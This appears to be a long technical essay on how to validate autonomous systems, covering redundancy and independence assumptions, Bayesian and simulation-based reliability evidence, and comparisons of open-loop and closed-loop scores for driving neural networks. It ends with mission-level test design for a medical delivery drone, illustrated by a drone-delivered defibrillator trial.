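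Engineers have long improved machines in small steps, replacing a weak part with one that tests better and concluding that the whole has improved. Littlewood and Strigini accept this argument only where the interactions among parts are simple and well understood, such as when separate functions run on separate hardware. They also cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. The argument is especially hard to make for neural networks, since retraining can change a network's response to many inputs at once.

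### Testing redundant channels separately

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, want driverless cars to cause at most one death per billion hours, about a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Showing this by driving would take around 30 billion miles, so they argue for a different kind of evidence. For planning, they propose formal rules, which let them prove that a car with accurate perception never causes a crash. They argue that developers can test perception on recordings, because a car's driving has little effect on what its sensors detect, and can repeat the test after every major update.

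A billion hours of recordings is still out of reach, so the proposed design uses three perception subsystems based on different technologies. Each decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. The car therefore overlooks a danger only if at least two subsystems overlook it. Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, and any two miss it together with probability at most c × p², where c is 1 if failures are independent. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that the car misses a danger is at most 3cp². The same bound applies to false alarms, which can cause needless emergency stops, so the total probability of error is at most 6cp². With c equal to 1, an error rate of about one in 77,000 per subsystem is enough to bring this total down to one in a billion. Each subsystem then needs on the order of 100,000 hours of testing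 instead of a billion.

This enormous saving depends entirely on c. Suppose a car has two channels that each fail once in 10,000 cases, and it is in danger only when both fail. If they fail independently, both fail once in 100 million cases. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures are caused by thick fog that disables both. Fog alone then makes both fail once in a million cases, a hundred times as often. Making the channels more reliable in clear weather would hardly reduce this rate, because fog causes about 99% of the joint failures.

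The same 1% overlap increases the required testing even more for the three-subsystem design. If each pair of subsystems shares 1% of its failures, the total failure rate is close to 6 × 0.01 × p, where p is the failure rate of each subsystem. To reach one failure in a billion hours, each subsystem may fail only about once in 60 million hours, so the testing grows from about 100,000 hours to tens of millions.

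Two channels can fail together even when no single event disables both. Suppose the sun is low in one case out of 1,000. Each channel then fails 10% of the time, independently of the other, and neither ever fails in ordinary light. Each still fails once in 10,000 cases overall, but both fail together once in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent across all cases. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect for programs written by separate teams, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli recount, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

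Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that some pairs of sensors make completely uncorrelated errors. This is more plausible for radar and cameras, which work on different physical principles, than for two programs written to the same specification. It would be much less plausible for two copies of one neural network. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly all at once.

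Testing can't show that channels fail independently at these levels. Butler and Finelli imagine channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. Engineers could run them for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they are independent. The system would then be about 300 times less reliable than they believed. Validating channels separately therefore replaces an untestable claim about the whole system with an equally untestable assumption of independence. It is still worth doing, because engineers can search for shared causes of failure, such as fog, low sun, a common power supply or a common map, and test those conditions directly, though they can't count the causes they have missed.

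### Starting from prior evidence

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything the developers knew before the first flight. Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge as a prior, a statement of how probable each failure rate seemed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that when the target is extreme, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. In their example, an assessor who wants to expect a million hours before the next failure, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours before testing starts.

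Conservative Bayesian methods require a more modest statement of prior belief and assume the worst about whatever it leaves open. Suppose that design reviews and component tests make an assessor 90% confident that the medical aircraft fails at most once in 1,000 missions, and the developers want to show that it fails at most once in 100. The least favourable prior consistent with this belief puts 90% of the probability on exactly one in 1,000 and the other 10% just above one in 100. Much higher rates would soon produce failures, so a rate just over the limit is the hardest to rule out. After n missions without failure, the odds in favour of the lower rate are 9 × (0.999/0.99)ⁿ. They reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after 83 missions instead of 299.

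The saving disappears if the assessor is less sure. With 50% prior confidence, the same method requires 326 missions. For road deaths, 90% prior confidence that the rate is one-tenth of the human rate reduces the required miles without a death from 275 million to about 76 million, which is still a very long test.

The 90% needs justification, and one source of evidence is the developer's record with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula in which n successes in n earlier projects give an expected probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed, so eight successes would give 90%. But an earlier project counts as a success only if someone demonstrated that the system met its reliability target, and the new system has to resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that resemblance.

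### Simulating rare events on purpose

A simulator can run day and night, but ordinary simulation wastes almost all of that time on uneventful trips. Estimating a crash rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 crashes, which means simulating about 96 million flights for an aircraft that crashes once in a million flights.

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated flights needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then correcting for the difference. Suppose violent gusts occur on one flight in 10,000 and crash one in 100 of those flights. Engineers can put violent gusts into every simulated flight and expect the 96 crashes they need within 9,600 flights. They then multiply the observed crash rate of 1% by one in 10,000 to recover the true rate of one in a million. This gives the same precision as before with one ten-thousandth of the flights.

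The correction works only if the engineers know how often such gusts occur. If the true figure is one flight in 1,000, their estimated crash rate is ten times too low. They must also know which conditions are dangerous, because a simulation made entirely of gusty flights can't reveal a software fault that causes crashes in still air. They can include some ordinary flights to catch such faults, but a rare one will still take as long to find as it did before.

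The simulator also has to be accurate in extreme conditions, where real data are scarcest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that any driving simulator, even one that perfectly predicts the crash rate of one version of the driving software, can miss a new danger in the next version. For example, the new version might, with a probability of one in 100 million, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. A simulator that doesn't model their confusion will miss this danger. The researchers therefore consider validating a simulator to be as hard as validating the driving software itself.

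### Counting less severe events

Crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, which is why the distances in the last column of the RAND table are so much shorter. A developer could measure the crash rate and infer the death rate from it, but only by assuming that the proportion of crashes that are fatal is the same as for human drivers, about 0.6% on RAND's figures for reported crashes. A driverless car might avoid most parking bumps yet handle a few high-speed situations badly. If it had half as many crashes as human drivers but 2% of them killed someone, its death rate would be 1.9 per 100 million miles, well above the 1.09 for human drivers.

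Near misses are even more frequent. One way to measure them is to count disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver has to take over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a developer can keep the count low by driving on easy roads. They also doubt that near misses predict crashes in the rare, difficult situations that matter most.

Both sides of a comparison must also count the same events. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes by human drivers may go unreported, whereas a test fleet may record every scrape. Google's cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles up to 2015, but seven were too minor to require a report to the authorities. The crash rate is about 850 per 100 million miles if all 11 count, or about 310 if only the other four do, which is a very small sample.

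Less severe events are still the best early evidence about injuries and ordinary crashes, because they measure that harm directly. They are weaker evidence about deaths, but developers can strengthen the inference by checking whether serious crashes have the same causes as minor ones.

### What thirty missions can show

For many practical questions, a small mission-level test is enough. The component scores for the medical aircraft were consistent with any success rate between 10% and 98%. If it completes 24 of 30 missions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. The developers would then know that the aircraft works much of the time and that its success rate is well below 99%.

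Thirty missions also have a 96% chance of exposing a fault that ruins one mission in ten. The chance falls to 26% for a fault that ruins one in 100, and to 3% for one in 1,000. Many faults at the interfaces between systems occur frequently. Dispatch software that rounds off coordinates does so on every flight, and a single mission can reveal the problem if the testers choose a destination near a ridge.

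Testers can learn far more from a failure than from a success. If the developers claim one failure in 1,000 missions, the chance of seeing any failure in 30 is only 3%, so a single one is good reason to doubt the claim. The same holds for assumptions about redundancy. At 20 obstacles per flight, an aircraft with two cameras encounters 600 obstacles in 30 flights. If the developers have calculated that both cameras miss an obstacle once in 100 million encounters, the chance of seeing this even once in 600 is about six in a million. One joint miss would therefore be almost conclusive evidence that the calculation is wrong, while 600 encounters without one would not rule out a rate of one in 200.

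## Experiments: the same software scored in parts and in operation

In a simulator, researchers can score a program on a fixed sequence of images, let the same program drive through the same scene, and compare the two results.

### Steering networks on images and at the wheel

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, scored two neural networks both as components and in operation. The networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, turn pictures from a car's front camera into a steering angle. Developers wrote both for a 2016 competition run by the online-education company Udacity. The networks have no separate detector or planner, so the component metric is the error in the steering angle.

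The researchers generated 50 random scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. For the open-loop test, the simulator produced a sequence of images for each scenario and the correct steering angle for each image. The score was the mean absolute error, which is the average difference, in either direction, between the network's angle and the correct one. For the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car, and the score was the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane. A network passed the open-loop test if its mean absolute error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre.

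The two tests gave different results for Autumn in 22 scenarios and for Chauffeur in 17. In all 39 cases, the network passed the image test but failed the driving test.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, added a third network, Komanda, and raised the number of scenarios to 90, enough to include every pairing of settings such as weather, road type and speed. In the table, a car "strayed" if it went about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

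| Network | Scenarios with a small error on images | Of these, car strayed | Scenarios with a large error on images | Of these, car strayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 40 (75%) | 37 | 36 (97%) |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 57 (76%) | 15 | 15 (100%) |
| Komanda | 66 | 53 (80%) | 24 | 23 (96%) |

A large error was a good predictor of a violation, but a small one was little evidence of safety, since the car still strayed in at least three-quarters of those cases. The paper's abstract states that large errors always led to violations, but the results include two exceptions. In both, the scores were very close to the pass limits and the road was short. Ul Haq and colleagues think the car would have strayed further on a longer road.

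The high failure rates are weak evidence of how the cars would perform in ordinary driving. On Udacity's test recording, the three networks had average errors of only 0.9° to 1.4°. That recording shows a sunny day, whereas the scenarios included rain, snow and fog. Unfamiliar weather may explain why the cars strayed so often, but it doesn't by itself explain why the two tests disagreed, because both used the same scenarios and simulator.

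The number of disagreements also depends on the pass limits. The researchers set the limit for steering error on images at 2.5°, which they calculated would take a car one metre off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct for a car travelling in a straight line at 2.5° to its lane. But a car that keeps its front wheels turned 2.5° too far follows a curve, and a typical one would be about four metres off centre after the same time. The image limit may therefore have been too generous, which would inflate the number of networks that passed on images but failed when driving. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit still left many disagreements. They also calculated a rank correlation, which needs no limits and measures how closely two orderings match, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The correlation between steering error and distance from the lane centre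 was below 0.5 for all three networks.

Open-loop tests require far fewer resources, so it would help to know when they can reliably replace closed-loop ones. Ul Haq and colleagues searched for such conditions in more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours to simulate. Their best rule for predicting that the tests would agree applied to Chauffeur on certain straight roads, and it was right only 71% of the time. Disagreement was easier to predict, as the two tests of Autumn disagreed about 95% of the time on curved roads. The rules differed for each network, so a developer could not apply them to a new one.

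### How small errors add up

In one scenario, the network's steering error was below 1° on every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

An average error that ignores direction does not distinguish errors that cancel out from errors that accumulate. A network that steers alternately 1° too far left and 1° too far right has the same average error as one that always steers 1° too far right. At 30 km/h, a car heading 1° to the right of its lane drifts sideways by about 15 centimetres a second and is a metre off centre after seven seconds. This drift never happens in an open-loop test, because the next image comes from the correct path regardless of how the network steered.

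Networks that learn by imitating human drivers may be unable to notice that they have drifted and steer back, as a good driver would, because their training data contain few examples of a car in the wrong place. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) describes how a network that leaves the human driver's path meets situations that were rare in training. It then makes larger errors, which take it further from the path.

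A later replication found more support for component tests. In *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison after reconsidering several of its assumptions, and added a small radio-controlled car. They found that errors on images matched driving failures, both in the simulator and on the physical car, as long as they looked at the stretch of road just before the failure, used similar-looking images and had accurate labels.

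This suggests that the component scores contained the information, but averaging them over a whole drive hid it. A short burst of errors before a bend barely changes the average for a long road. The finding is most useful for diagnosis, since engineers know which stretch came just before a failure only after the car has failed. To predict failures, they would need another way to identify the critical stretches.

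### Distance from a human driver's path

Most newer driving networks plan a path for the next few seconds, and a separate controller turns the path into steering and braking. The traditional open-loop score for the path is displacement error, the distance between the planned positions and a human driver's recorded positions. Testers either average this distance over the whole path or measure it only at the end of the path.

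Displacement error can favour the more dangerous of two plans. Suppose the human driver passed a parked van with 50 centimetres to spare. A plan that runs 60 centimetres closer to the van hits it, but stays close to the human's path. A plan that stops safely behind the van ends many metres from where the human did, and gets a much worse score.

Researchers have had doubts about scores on recordings for years. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-Based Driving Models*, by Codevilla and colleagues, was an early source of doubt. According to *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026), Codevilla and colleagues noted that these scores may not sufficiently explain how well a camera-based network drives.

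*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two later findings. In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving. The program that won the open-loop part of a planning contest that year did poorly in the closed-loop part. In 2024, Zhiqi Li and colleagues showed that a simple network could match the best displacement scores on nuScenes, the public set of driving recordings, using only the car's own speed and acceleration. A car usually keeps moving much as it was, so a network can score well on most recordings without detecting the road or other traffic.

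Wang and colleagues at Bosch also compared displacement error with closed-loop driving for seven networks. UniAD had the smallest error but ranked sixth at driving, while Hydra-NeXt ranked fourth on error and first at driving. If smaller errors reliably went with better driving, the rank correlation would be close to −1. The paper reports −0.36, but the figures in its table give −0.14. Seven networks are too few to rule out a relationship, since the 95% confidence interval around −0.14 runs from about −0.8 to 0.7 by a standard approximation.

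Open-loop error, which is measured on recordings, does seem informative when developers compare versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, whose researchers trained networks of a single family with varying amounts of data and computing power. Within that family, open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a predictable mathematical relationship. The relationship broke down across different designs, so open-loop error would be much less informative for a buyer comparing networks from different suppliers.

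### Weighting errors by the harm they could do

One response to these findings was to change what the component score counts. The planner-centric score of 2020 and its 2023 rival weight a perception error by how it affects the vehicle's plan, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi weight each object by its position and movement. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, first presented in 2020 and posted online in 2025) describes a score that accounts for how badly a collision would hurt someone.

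Their score starts from ordinary measures of how accurately a system detects and tracks objects, and requires more accuracy for nearby objects. It then predicts where the car and every real object will be over the next few seconds, a period slightly longer than the car needs to brake to a stop. The period is longer in bad weather because the car takes longer to stop. If the system has missed an object that will come unsafely close to the car, the score estimates the speed of the impact and who would be hit. It then multiplies the result for that image by 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, by 0.75 if it would risk minor injuries, by 0.5 if it would risk serious ones, and by zero if it would probably kill someone.

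Suppose a system misses one pedestrian out of 20. The score for the image falls by only a few percentage points if that pedestrian is in no danger, but the score falls to zero if the car would probably kill the pedestrian. The designers chose the numbers 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

NAVSIM, a benchmark introduced in 2024, similarly changes how plans are scored. It gives a network real camera and sensor recordings, then simulates the car following the path the network plans for the next four seconds. All other road users move exactly as they did in the recording. The test is still open-loop, because nothing the car does affects what the network receives next. But the score depends on what would happen to the car, so a plan can differ from the human driver's without penalty.

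The score multiplies three terms:

no at-fault collision × stays on drivable road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

The first two terms act as gates. A plan that causes a crash or leaves the road can lose its whole score for that scene. If a plan passes both gates, keeps a safe time gap, is comfortable and makes 80% of the possible progress, its score is (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or about 92%.

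Bench2Drive, also from 2024, is a closed-loop benchmark in which the network drives 220 short routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator where other road users react to the car. The routes include 44 kinds of situation that require interaction with others. Its driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42.

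Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 driving networks and found NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores for eight of them:

| Network | NAVSIM score (rank) | Bench2Drive driving score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 83.0 (2) |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 89.2 (1) |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 66.8 (5) |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 76.2 (3) |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 73.9 (4) |
| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 61.7 (6) |
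| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 60.0 (7) |
| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 45.8 (8) |

To calculate the rank correlation, they take the difference between each network's two ranks, square it and add up the squares. SafeDrive drops two places, which contributes 4. Four other networks move by one place and contribute 1 each, so the sum is 8. For n networks with no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × sum / (n × (n² − 1)). With eight networks, that is 1 − 48/504, or about 0.90.

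This result is much better than the one for displacement error. If the two orders were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation this strong only about twice in 1,000 samples. That shows that some relationship exists, but not how strong it is. By the same approximation as before, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.98. The true correlation could be strong enough to replace many closed-loop tests, or so weak that the two orders would often rank networks differently.

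The three weakest networks also account for much of the agreement, because they rank sixth, seventh and eighth on both benchmarks. Among the top five on NAVSIM, the rank correlation is only 0.6, which could easily arise by chance with so few networks. Telling a good network from a poor one is easier than choosing among the best, which is where a buyer is more likely to need help.

Even eight may overstate the amount of evidence. DriveSuprim, Hydra-NeXt and Hydra-MDP have an author in common, so they may share strengths and weaknesses. Wang and colleagues did not run any of the networks themselves. They tried to match results from the same version of each network, but acknowledge that the versions may have differed in design or training data. Most of the driving scores come from a single run, and a network's score can vary by about five points between runs. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt are 2.3 points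 apart, so a second run could reverse their order. Several networks with high driving scores, including SimLingo and HiP-AD, are missing from the comparison because Wang and colleagues found no NAVSIM score for them.

SafeDrive is the clearest case of disagreement. It was the best of all eight at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap, but came fifth at driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which NAVSIM rewards and Bench2Drive penalizes as too slow, but their own data make that explanation doubtful. SafeDrive had the third-highest progress score, above both of the networks that overtook it. Wang and colleagues also say they used a version of the driving score that reports slow driving separately and allows more time for each route. The cause of SafeDrive's fall remains unclear, and someone would have to watch the failed runs to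 find it.

The parts of the NAVSIM score differ in how well they predict the driving score. Progress has a rank correlation of 0.83 with it, staying on the road 0.71, time to collision 0.59 and avoiding collisions only 0.45. One reason for the low figure is that all eight networks avoid at-fault collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of scenes, so they differ little on this measure. Another is that the driving score depends heavily on how much of the route a car completes, so a network can raise it without crashing less often. Even a perfect correlation with the driving score would therefore not show that NAVSIM predicts safety.

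Wang and colleagues also propose a simpler score, which multiplies only the results for collisions, staying on the road and progress. It gives the same correlation of 0.90, even when collisions are left out. Eight networks are evidently too few to show which formula is best.

*Lao Siji* (2026), a preprint about the open-source driver-assistance program openpilot, provides a small further check on NAVSIM. It compares six driving models on NAVSIM and on closed-loop simulators, including one that uses neural networks to rebuild real recorded streets. DrivoR scored best on NAVSIM but came no higher than third on the main score of any closed-loop benchmark. This ranking is weak evidence against NAVSIM, because the two models that led two of those benchmarks had received extra closed-loop training, and both had trained in the simulator that one of the benchmarks uses. The other four had not trained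 in that simulator and failed at least half of its scenes, perhaps partly because its images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore chose not to calculate a rank correlation.

Their breakdown of failures fits the earlier work on steering. In every model without closed-loop training, sideways errors caused at least 2.5 times as many failed scenes as frontal collisions. In the two models with such training, sideways errors and frontal collisions caused about equal numbers of failures. Closed-loop training, which gives models practice in recovering from their own mistakes, seems to have reduced the kind of drift that Ul Haq and colleagues observed.

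### Why the scores disagree

Guan and colleagues give four structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. The first is that the network faces situations created by a human driver's choices in an open-loop test, but by its own choices in a closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues describe how this can matter even without a steering error. A network that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses perhaps 2% of its progress on NAVSIM. On a longer route, the same habit can make the car miss a green light, wait through the red one and eventually run out of time. They present this as a possible mechanism, which their data can't confirm.

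The second reason is that open-loop scores often penalize good alternatives, such as stopping behind the parked van. NAVSIM largely removes this problem because it scores a plan by its consequences.

In NAVSIM, other road users still cannot react, because their movements come from a recording. If a car cuts in sharply, the recorded driver behind carries on as before, and the manoeuvre may look safe. A real driver might brake or swerve and cause a crash. The recording can also make a safe plan look dangerous. A plan that edges into a queue of traffic may count as a collision, although a real driver would have made room.

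Guan and colleagues' fourth reason is that closed-loop results depend on things outside the network, including the controller, the simulator's physics and chance. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a network that scores well on recordings by planning positions close to the human driver's, even if the controller can't steer the car smoothly through them. The paper's method won first place in a closed-loop driving competition by refining the plans to make them easier to follow.

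This last reason also calls for caution with closed-loop scores, because a network may do badly in a simulator due to its controller, and a different controller might change the ranking. Scores also depend on the scoring rules. Hydra-NeXt has a driving score of 65.9 under the rules that deduct points for slow driving and 73.9 under the rules that Wang and colleagues used. This eight-point difference is larger than the gap between first and second place in their comparison.

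Component tests with real images and closed-loop tests with simulated ones have different weaknesses, and Guan and colleagues recommend using at least one of each. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, gives open-loop scores a smaller role, as auxiliary indicators, because they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from mistakes. Both surveys count speed and repeatability as strengths of open-loop tests. These strengths matter to developers who want to check every new version of a network.

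### From a simulator to a small physical car

Results from closed-loop simulation may not carry over to a physical vehicle. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested this in *Mind the Gap!* with a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car and a detailed simulated copy. They matched the simulated camera to the real one and had three networks, including Chauffeur, keep the car on a track.

The networks' steering angles were statistically indistinguishable in the simulator and on the physical car, but the cars' paths differed, as did the networks' uncertainty. The researchers measured uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network many times and recording how much its output varied. A developer who compared only the steering angles would have concluded that the simulator was a faithful substitute and missed these differences. Some of the difference in the paths may be measurement error,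 though, because the physical car could not record its own position and the researchers had to train another network to estimate it from the camera images.

They then ran 642 simulations with altered images to see whether failures carried over. When they degraded the images, the physical car failed more often and more severely than the simulated one. When they made small changes designed to mislead the network, the physical car was more robust. Because the simulator underestimated failures in the first case and overestimated them in the second, engineers can't correct a simulator's failure rate with a single safety margin.

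Simulation was still useful for choosing physical tests. Stocco and colleagues found that they could halve the number of physical tests by using the networks' uncertainty in the simulator to select which conditions to test. This supports the Department of Defense's approach of running many cheap tests before a few realistic ones, although a small car on one track is limited evidence.

The physical car drove slowly, alone, on a closed track whose layout the researchers knew. Bench2Drive adds traffic, but only in simulation. Neither includes the people and supporting systems that a mission depends on. A closed-loop simulation of the medical aircraft could reveal the loop of gusts and search turns if the simulated camera swings when the aircraft tilts. But if every simulated flight begins with the casualty's correct location, the simulation will not reveal that the dispatch software rounds off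 coordinates.

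## How a mission-level test is designed and run

A mission-level test of the medical aircraft has to begin with the emergency call. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, that autonomy does not change the basic steps of test design. Testers identify the tasks the system is meant to perform, choose measurable outcomes, list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and pick test points that support conclusions about all those conditions. Autonomy does change how well the usual techniques work at each step.

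### From the users' work to a thread and a boundary

DOT&E wants testers to derive each mission thread from a careful analysis of how a unit will use the system, based on documents such as the unit's list of essential tasks. For a missile, the thread is to acquire the target, pass on its position, fire, and achieve the intended damage. For the medical aircraft, testers might sit in the rescue service's control room and read its call records. They may find steps that the engineers left out, such as the caller having to leave the casualty to get a phone signal.

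Testers also have to decide where the thread ends. Lambrecht and Simpson (2015), in *Mission Effectiveness Methodology in Operational Testing*, a presentation from the same institute, ask where to "draw the box" around the Gray Eagle, a large US Army reconnaissance drone. It belongs to an aviation brigade but usually works for ground brigades, so testers must first decide who the end user of its information is. They advise testers to focus on the unit equipped with the system, because missions are given to units rather than to operators, who are given tasks.

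The medical aircraft's mission thread could end when the kit lands, when a bystander uses it, or when the patient leaves hospital. A test that ends at the landing leaves out the bystander's part in the mission. Survival matters most, but it also depends on ambulance crews and doctors, and measuring the aircraft's effect on it would take a great many patients. Ending the test when the bystander uses the kit is a reasonable compromise.

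A wide test boundary includes equipment that other organizations control. DOT&E may therefore require that a critical supporting system be available before the test begins, and that the office responsible for it sign the test plan.

### Defining success

Specifications are a poor source of mission metrics. Lambrecht and Simpson explain that requirements documents are usually lists of technical specifications, because contractors need targets that are easy to verify. They cite two types of unattended ground sensor as examples of how equipment can meet every requirement and still have no military use. Their own examples of mission metrics run from easy to difficult:

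| System | What the test measures | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur, a guided artillery shell | Whether it had the desired effect on the target, how accurate it was and how long the mission took | Easy |
| Gray Eagle drone | Whether its reports were timely, accurate and complete, and helped to answer the commander's questions | Moderate |
| Raven, a small drone used by infantry platoons | Whether its information made the mission more likely to succeed and changed the casualties on each side | Difficult |

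Mission-level testing gets harder as more human decisions come between the machine's output and the result. An Excalibur shell produces its effect directly, but a Gray Eagle drone produces a report, which is timely only if the person who asked for it can still act on it. To measure what a Raven drone contributes, testers have to run missions with and without it and compare the platoon's results. If the Raven raised the platoon's success rate from 60% to 75%, they would need about 150 missions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

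Some mission outcomes require judgement. For armoured vehicles, Lambrecht and Simpson propose that evaluators rate on a scale how well the unit accomplished its task and fulfilled the commander's intent, and also count losses. Testers can make such ratings less subjective by writing down in advance what each score means and having two evaluators rate the same recordings separately. Often they can replace the rating with a measurement. For example, they can time how long the bystander takes to fetch the kit instead of judging whether it landed "within easy reach".

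For the medical aircraft, a mission might count as a success only if the bystander uses the right item from the kit within 15 minutes of the call, nobody is hurt, and the aircraft stays at least 10 metres from everyone. Without the time limit and safety conditions, an aircraft could pass after searching for an hour or flying just above the casualty's head.

### A trial from emergency call to electric shock

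*The use of drone-delivered Automated External Defibrillators in the emergency response* (Smith, Powell and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial much like the one the medical aircraft needs. In September 2024, at a disused airfield in the UK, an autonomous drone carried a defibrillator, which treats cardiac arrest with an electric shock, to simulated emergencies. Each of 11 volunteers found a manikin that was not breathing and phoned a trained emergency call-handler. The handler alerted a remote pilot, who launched the drone and could intervene. The drone flew about 1.2 km, hovered at 10 metres and lowered the defibrillator on a winch. The volunteer then fetched it and tried to use it.

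The drone delivered the defibrillator in nine of the 11 missions, and the volunteer gave a shock in seven. In the two failed deliveries, connection problems triggered an automatic return to base. In the other two failures, the volunteer had the defibrillator but didn't manage to attach it. A test that ended at delivery would have counted both as successes. With so few missions, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 31% to 89%.

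The median time from call to shock was 9 minutes 13 seconds. The flight took only a quarter of that, and about half came after the drone arrived. The winch was slow, the carrying case was hard to open, and the handler's instructions sometimes conflicted with the defibrillator's recorded voice. Smith and colleagues also measured a possible harm, the interruption to chest compressions. The volunteers stopped compressions for a median of 2 minutes 32 seconds to fetch and use the defibrillator, although they were away from the manikin for only 16 seconds of that.

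These delays matter for studies that model only the drone's arrival. The 2026 review *Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care* describes a model based on 3,165 cardiac arrests in Stockholm County. In that model, drones arrived before ambulances in 93% of rural cases, by an average of 19 minutes, and in 32% of urban cases, by an average of 1.5 minutes. Several minutes of difficulty with the case would not erase the average rural lead, but could erase the urban one. Smith and colleagues report that 72 actual drone deployments in Sweden led to shocks for two patients.

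Smith and colleagues invited 22 people but cancelled ten missions because of the weather and one because of a technical problem, so they missed their target of 20. The result of seven out of 11 covers only the missions that went ahead, whereas a rescue service deciding how many ambulances to keep would also count the days when the drone can't fly. The trial left out the time needed to get a drone out of a hangar or obtain permission from air traffic control, both of which could slow a real response.

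### One event or several

Smith and colleagues ran the whole thread in a single event, and DOT&E wants testers to do the same wherever possible. If cost or safety prevents it, testers may divide the thread among several events, which must overlap so that each begins by repeating the end of the one before. They should repeat the conditions that affect performance from one event to the next, as far as they can, and keep the operations, surroundings and threats realistic and similar throughout. In the test plan, they must explain why a single event is impossible, how dividing the thread is likely to affect the evaluation, and what they will do about it.

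Suppose test A of the medical aircraft runs from the emergency call until the aircraft receives its destination, and test B runs from when the dispatcher sends the destination until the bystander uses the kit. Both tests cover sending the destination to the aircraft. Without this overlap, test A might end when the dispatcher presses "send" and test B might start with the destination already loaded, so nobody would test the link between the dispatcher and the aircraft.

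Even with the overlap, both tests can miss a fault in the shared step. In test A, the testers may check that a destination arrived without checking that it was correct. In test B, they may put the casualty on an open slope, where the aircraft succeeds even though the software has rounded off the coordinates. DOT&E guards against the first mistake by requiring testers to assess the quality and timeliness of information as well as whether it gets through. Repeating the same conditions in both tests guards against the second mistake only if those conditions include a casualty near a ridge.

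Overlap also doesn't show how problems build up over a mission. If each half succeeds 90% of the time, whole missions should succeed between 80% and 90% of the time, provided test B starts from the situations that test A produces. But test B probably starts on time, with a full battery and a crew who haven't just handled a confusing call. If long calls delay the launch until the light is poor, the real rate could be below 80%.

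Some sequences also return to an earlier part of the thread. When the aircraft can't find the casualty, the dispatcher may phone the caller again and send the aircraft a new destination mid-flight. This sequence starts in the part covered by test B, returns to the part covered by test A and then resumes the flight. Two tests that share only the sending of the first destination would never include it. Boeing also divided its tests of Starliner before the failed 2019 flight.

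### Building up to the full mission

A full mission is an expensive place to discover that the detector doesn't work, so testers build up to it. The Department of Defense guidebook of 2025 starts with isolated AI components, such as a detector and its camera. It then moves to assemblies such as the whole perception system, to complete vehicles, and finally to vehicles working with other systems. As the scope widens, testers also replace simulated elements with real ones:

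| Kind of test | What is real | What testers could learn about the medical aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulation | The software | How it searches in a huge range of terrain and weather |
| Processor in the loop | The software and the onboard computer | Whether it decides in time |
| Operator in the loop | Also the dispatchers and crew, at simulated controls | Whether people understand its reports and trust them to the right degree |
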